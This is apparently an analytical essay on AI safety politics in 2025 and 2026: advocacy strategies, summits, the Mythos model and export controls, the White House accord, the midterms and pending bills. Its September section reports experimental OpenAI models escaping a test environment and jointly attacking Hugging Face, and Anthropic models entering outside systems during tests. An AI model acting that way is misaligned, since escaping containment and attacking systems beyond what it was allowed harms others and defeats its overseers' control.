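Many advocates thought they should learn to "speak Republican" and present AI safety as AI security. A reader commenting on Leicht's essay supported this, arguing that safety is a moral concern about the harm we might do to others, while security is about the harm that might be done to us. The reader thought that in an age of power politics, only concern about security would make governments cooperate. The reader wanted governments to treat AI itself as a potential adversary, and so counted loss of control as a security problem.

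Leicht objected to giving an old agenda a new name. He imagined a head of AI security going to Congress and arguing, as before, for limits on open models and caution about loss of control. Members would ask what had changed, and he would need a better answer than that Republicans preferred the word "security". Advocates had already added export controls and secure data centres to their platform without changing their reputation. Leicht thought they would have to give something up, and asked whether they would still object to an AI arms race and to the military's growing role in AI. A group that did would struggle to present itself as a security organisation.

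Britain's renamed institute changed its agenda but kept its work on loss of control, so people mainly concerned about catastrophe lost little. They lost more in the American renaming, because CAISI's list of tasks left out loss of control. The security framing protects work on what an enemy might do with AI, but it gives much less protection to work on whether American companies can control their own systems, and none to work on discrimination.

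It may also discourage criticism of the race with China. Another of Leicht's readers quoted a history of the 1950s campaign for a nuclear test ban, in which scientists who had started from moral concerns found they had to uphold nuclear deterrence to influence policy. In a March 2025 essay on "securitisation", Leicht argued that AI's move into national security was not inevitable.

### Whittlestone's three paths

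Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was less gloomy about the same problem. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she recommended that advocates try to raise political interest, look for policies that also serve other goals, and prepare proposals for the next rise in concern. She thought no single organisation could do all of this, but several could if they coordinated.

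To raise ministers' interest in government capacity to test AI models, for example, an advocate could show them what testers have already found, such as the security flaws that CAISI and the British institute discovered in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Whittlestone thought it reasonable to assume that some people would care more if they knew more, but acknowledged that this had limits.

An advocate who took the government's priorities as fixed would present the same testers as useful for other reasons. In Whittlestone's example, the advocate would argue that officials who understand what models can do are better placed to spot useful applications and defend the country against foreign threats. Whittlestone insisted that these other benefits had to be genuine, and warned against promoting safety policies under false pretences. She also suggested using AI to develop vaccines, which could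 protect against pathogens designed with AI, and preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure.

To prepare for later, advocates would draft policies that governments would not yet accept. Testing of American models depended on the companies' consent, so an advocate might write a bill that made testing compulsory, specify which models it covered and what would happen if one failed, and keep the bill ready.

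Policies with a second benefit come closest to the cheap measures that Leicht said the movement lacked, but they leave out measures that only reduce risk. A government that wants growth may pay for testers, but that goal gives it no reason to let them block a release. It may not pay much for the testers either. Peter Wildeford (2025) pointed out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the new institutes in France and India were mainly joint programmes between existing bodies, with no new resources.

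### Waiting for an incident

Experts in Paris spoke to Fortune of a "freak out moment", an event frightening enough to make governments act. Political support for nuclear power, for example, fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and terrorist attacks have often led to new security laws. Whittlestone thought a high-profile failure or a stunning new ability might have this effect with AI, which was one of her reasons for having proposals ready.

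Leicht had already objected in February that AI might go well until the first serious accident, which could itself be a catastrophe. A month later, Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* explained how this could happen. As models become more capable, safeguards may stop amateurs from misusing them, but the people who still get through will be determined and well resourced, and may do enormous harm on their first success. Near misses will not serve as a warning, because a test that catches a dangerous model before release rarely makes national news. Job losses may come too gradually to produce a shock.

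Even a real disaster might not help safety advocates. A cyberattack carried out with AI looks much like any other, so politicians might tighten network security and turn to other issues before investigators established AI's role. Similarly, serious discussion of whether Covid had escaped from a laboratory began years after the pandemic had killed millions. A shock could also draw attention to the wrong issue, as when a deepfake that caused a market panic led to rules about deepfakes. Leicht suspected that the first shock would determine politicians' positions on later ones.

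These objections are much stronger against waiting than against preparing, since little is lost if a draft bill is never needed. Leicht still wanted policy organisations to prepare by getting better at tracing harm to AI quickly, while politicians were still paying attention, and by building alliances with unions and AI ethicists, whom a shock might suddenly make important. His advice on alliances is hard to reconcile with his February warning about coalitions. Perhaps he was warning only against opportunistic alliances, not long-term ones, but advocates would often struggle to tell the two apart.

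### Experts or a mass movement

By autumn 2025 some advocates had concluded that only voters could move politicians. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk from AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, was holding protests.

The gains insiders had won were proving fragile. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cited the loss of Biden's order and European plans to weaken and delay the AI Act. It also reported that investors and executives had launched Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups, with more than $100 million. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, recommended following the climate movement, in which groups with very different methods work towards one goal.

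In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued that AI safety was unsuited to a popular movement. Movements need simple demands that stay the same, while useful safety policy changes with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have been defending an unworkable demand by 2025. Its members would also be unable to tell whether they were succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expected other causes, such as general hostility to technology companies, to take over the movement.

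Leicht also thought it would damage existing public support. Senators had taken the opposition to the moratorium seriously because they believed it was genuine, and they might dismiss the next wave of calls if they learned that safety funders had organised it. He preferred narrow groups that could each speak for a real constituency. His model was Encode, a youth organisation that had worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

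A 2025 poll by Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. This fits Leicht's fear that a broad movement would drop the issue, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, used the result to argue that advocacy on extinction risk might make no progress without allies. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies would shape the result. John Sherman, who makes programmes about AI risk for a general audience, said, "We have to take side roads to get to the destination," and wanted to start with parents and neighbours of data centres.

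They disagree about whether such allies would take up the fear of extinction or push it aside. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm the coalition, citing the dispute over data centres' water use. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes concern about concentration of power as common ground, and suggests looking for it in unions, churches and town halls. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* accepts that advocates cannot avoid the politics of chips, licences and treaties, but advises them to say nothing about immigration or the Middle East, because any opinion on those subjects would lose them credibility with somebody.

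Militants are a further risk, though they can sometimes help moderates. Rogers noted that Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular but raised the profile of home insulation, and that moderate groups then made progress. Leicht had already argued that militants help moderates only when people can tell the two apart, which shared funders would make difficult. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had feared this kind of association. Transformer argued, however, that organised politics gives anger a safer outlet, and that decades of climate activism had not led to comparable violence.

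A mass movement may also be too slow. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK took hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. But Parliament banned the slave trade twenty years after the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran of campaigns on inequality and emissions, describes a fight by experts and the public against companies and governments as "AT BEST slow going".

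### Forecasts

Some of this advice rested on testable predictions. Wildeford, a prominent forecaster, wrote in the week of the Paris summit that the consensus on AI had been very different in each year since 2022, and that he expected it to be "quite different" again in 2026. He compared the mood to early reactions to Covid, when people first dismissed the disease and then predicted that it would permanently transform society. He hoped concern about safety would return, but he did not predict a direction, so an even sharper turn against safety would also have fulfilled his forecast.

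Leicht's forecast could more easily prove wrong. He saw "notably little hope" that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028, though he did not say whether bills, campaign promises or spending would show that they had. Salib predicted that there would be no federal action on AI safety "anytime soon". His case for accepting imperfect state laws depended on that prediction, because a serious bill in Congress would have given advocates a reason to wait.

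## How the politics of AI safety changed in 2026

### The New Delhi summit

The fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park took place in New Delhi in February 2026. India called it the AI Impact Summit and organised it around the themes of people, planet and progress. Of the seven working groups that prepared the programme, only the one on "safe and trusted AI" focused mainly on risk. The others covered subjects such as skills, science and access to computing power.

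The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration, but both endorsed this one, which was voluntary and committed them to little. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the administration rejected global governance of AI. A year after Paris, governments at the summit still focused mainly on spreading and using AI.

### Mythos and the return of testing

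Two months later, a new model, Anthropic's Mythos, unsettled the administration. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected companies and agencies access so they could fix their own systems first. *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, reports that the White House objected on security grounds when Anthropic proposed expanding access from about 50 companies to 120.

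On 5 May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the renamed US safety institute, examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that the White House was considering an order under which models would come out "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The FDA must approve a drug before it can be sold, so Hassett was describing a licensing system, which the administration had opposed.

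Platformer concluded that officials had come to accept concerns they had mocked a year earlier, and that the "hand-wringing" Vance had dismissed was justified. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. Policy did change, but Platformer overstated how far officials had changed their minds. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune report, observed that officials justified the new testing by immediate threats to national security, and much less by ethics or existential danger. Mythos frightened them because a hostile government might use something like it against American infrastructure. They had already accepted that kind of danger in their 2025 action plan, and it did not require them to believe that developers might lose control of a model.

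Trump officials also still opposed regulation by the states. Platformer cited an Axios report that they were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow the military "all lawful use" of its models. So some officials were removing Anthropic's products from government while others were trying to get more agencies access to Mythos.

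Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that evaluations could become "another political tool". Other critics feared that the government would hold back models it considered "woke". Testing still depended on the companies' cooperation, and CAISI was in some disorder, having hired a director in April and dismissed him within days.

### The June order and the export controls

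Trump signed the expected order on 2 June, asking companies to submit new models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Lobbyists had reportedly got that period cut from 90 days. Submission was voluntary, and the order stated that it was not intended to create a licensing system. Biden's order had required companies to share test results for the largest models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law to bar anyone who was not an American national from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. On 26 June Anthropic said that the government would allow a small group of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and by 1 July Fable 5 was open to the public worldwide. Meanwhile,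 OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

*The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, said the policy was volatile and did not make anyone safer. The EU, for example, had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost it within days. Foreign safety institutes also lost access, so fewer people could study the models. Restricting a model just before its release also does nothing to slow the work inside a company. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that companies now faced licensing in practice.

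By July, the government had forced a developer to withdraw its best models, which Biden never did. The vibe shift of 2025 was over, if it meant that Washington would leave AI companies alone. But the administration had not published a standard that a model could pass or fail, and the rule it applied to Anthropic covered who could use the models, not whether the models themselves were under control.

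### September

That question became harder to avoid after July, when experimental OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores code. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems during security tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Leicht had feared that nobody would trace an AI-assisted attack to AI until politicians had lost interest, but in these cases the developers identified the cause themselves.

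In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, and Democrats in Congress began to call for urgent action. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay asking for slower development. He wrote that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over "the entire internet". Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. In 2025 Altman had opposed compulsory approval of new models. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he now wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination.

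Trump answered on 14 September in a series of social media posts. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and asked why the leaders of an industry would demand rules that could bankrupt them. *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report published by RTL Today, contrasted his posts with alarm elsewhere. The UN's human rights chief wanted urgent action, and the Security Council was preparing to discuss AI. China's minister of state security had just described AI as a danger to national security, although he was mainly worried about how foreign powers would use it.

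Trump's posts can be reconciled with his June controls, because a policy of beating China supports keeping an American hacking tool away from foreigners but not slowing down American companies. The administration had come to fear what people might do with advanced AI, but Trump still dismissed the fear that AI might act against its makers.

His allies had a more substantial reply to Amodei. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in the spring, said that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed, and warned Congress against passing rules it did not yet understand. No law forces Anthropic to train its next model, but a company that stops alone may fall behind the others, which is why Altman spoke of coordination. Sacks and other investors suspected that the largest developers wanted rules to protect their lead, as Vance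 had suggested in Paris.

*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), an Axios analysis, described Democrats as alarmed and divided. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and imprison violators for up to 20 years, while others asked for a select committee or federal safety reviews. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called his members together to discuss a response, and Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. Leicht had seen little hope of this in 2025.

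Some Republicans also broke with Trump. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Josh Hawley was investigating existential risk. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan to require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. On 10 September, Semafor reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

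On 16 September a coalition wrote to Thune and his Democratic counterpart, Chuck Schumer, and asked for more. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), called for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and a guarantee that stronger state laws would not be overridden. The signatories included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They told the Senate that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Some safety advocates had worried that broader alliances would sideline concern about these risks, but in this case their allies signed a letter that stated it explicitly.

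Basu thought Trump and the Democrats were so divided that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year, and probably through early 2029, whoever won Congress. Lobbying and political pressure might lead to narrow bipartisan measures, but these would still have to get past Trump's veto. In an opinion column published on 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that AI should accelerate without government ground rules, and contrasted Trump even with Xi Jinping. Trump was not entirely alone, since Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also considered the alarm excessive, and Johnson opposed an emergency moratorium. Gold's description fits the debate over whether to have rules at all, but Trump could still block legislation despite his isolation.

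### The White House accord

Four days after Gold's column, Trump hosted the heads of the main AI companies for lunch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". They promised internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. They also promised to ensure that their systems did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

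That promise deals with loss of control, the danger that Trump had called a hoax two weeks earlier. He had conceded that the companies should address it, but not that the government should make them. Like the Seoul commitments of 2024, the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, "project optimism" and self-police. Amodei signed and told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

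The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Commerce Department said the new term better conveyed the technology's promise. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

An Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the renamed centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its allocation of $10 million a year was about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politicians alter or suppress the centre's findings, though others thought it might bring the centre more money and influence. The administration had not said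 how it would check whether companies were complying with the accord.

### The midterm elections

Before the congressional elections of 3 November, AI companies and their investors funded super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on a campaign but may not coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, the largest network, opposed state regulation and drew much of its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supported candidates who wanted safeguards. The industry gave far more to Leading the Future than to Public First.

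Democrats won control of Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The PACs also backed many winners. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explained that most of these candidates ran in safe seats and would have won without help. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) reported that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. White's figures combine the two industries, so they do not show how AI's money did by itself.

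Those defeats do not prove that anyone lost a seat for supporting AI, either. The PACs had backed many Republicans, and Republicans lost across the country. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributed the result to exhaustion and exasperation with Trump, based on an Associated Press survey of voters in all 50 states. In the same survey, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

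Voters did care about AI data centres. Chow argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Time, 2026) that anger over them helped Democrats win key races. In exit polls published in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities opposed building one in their own community. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

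Opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Someone who votes against a data centre for these reasons may not object to more powerful AI, as long as the data centre is built elsewhere.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll from September came closer to the question of safety, finding that 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. But "serious harm" can mean lost jobs as easily as a rogue model, and the second question also measures distrust of the companies. None of these surveys shows that fear of catastrophe decided many votes, but they do suggest that politicians can support restrictions on the industry with little risk of a public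 backlash.

### The bills before Congress

In June, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered a draft AI law that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By 4 December, Congress had three stricter proposals before it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this a remarkable change in what was politically acceptable.

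| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A licence for every advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and limits on the pace of development |

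The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a draft text followed within about two weeks. Evaluators would test a model before a company used it, even internally, which matters because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended harm to others. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained abilities and require human oversight of their development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No serious bill had proposed such a power before, and it responds to the fear Amodei described in September.

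Hashim and colleagues thought the draft's greatest weakness was its timetable. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and it has just one, Maloy. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally signed on to the revised version, although Trahan said they were still talking.

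Meanwhile, the White House was pursuing its voluntary approach. Its new Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. None of the three proposals had become law, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control the agenda and can reintroduce the bills, but to enact them they will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.
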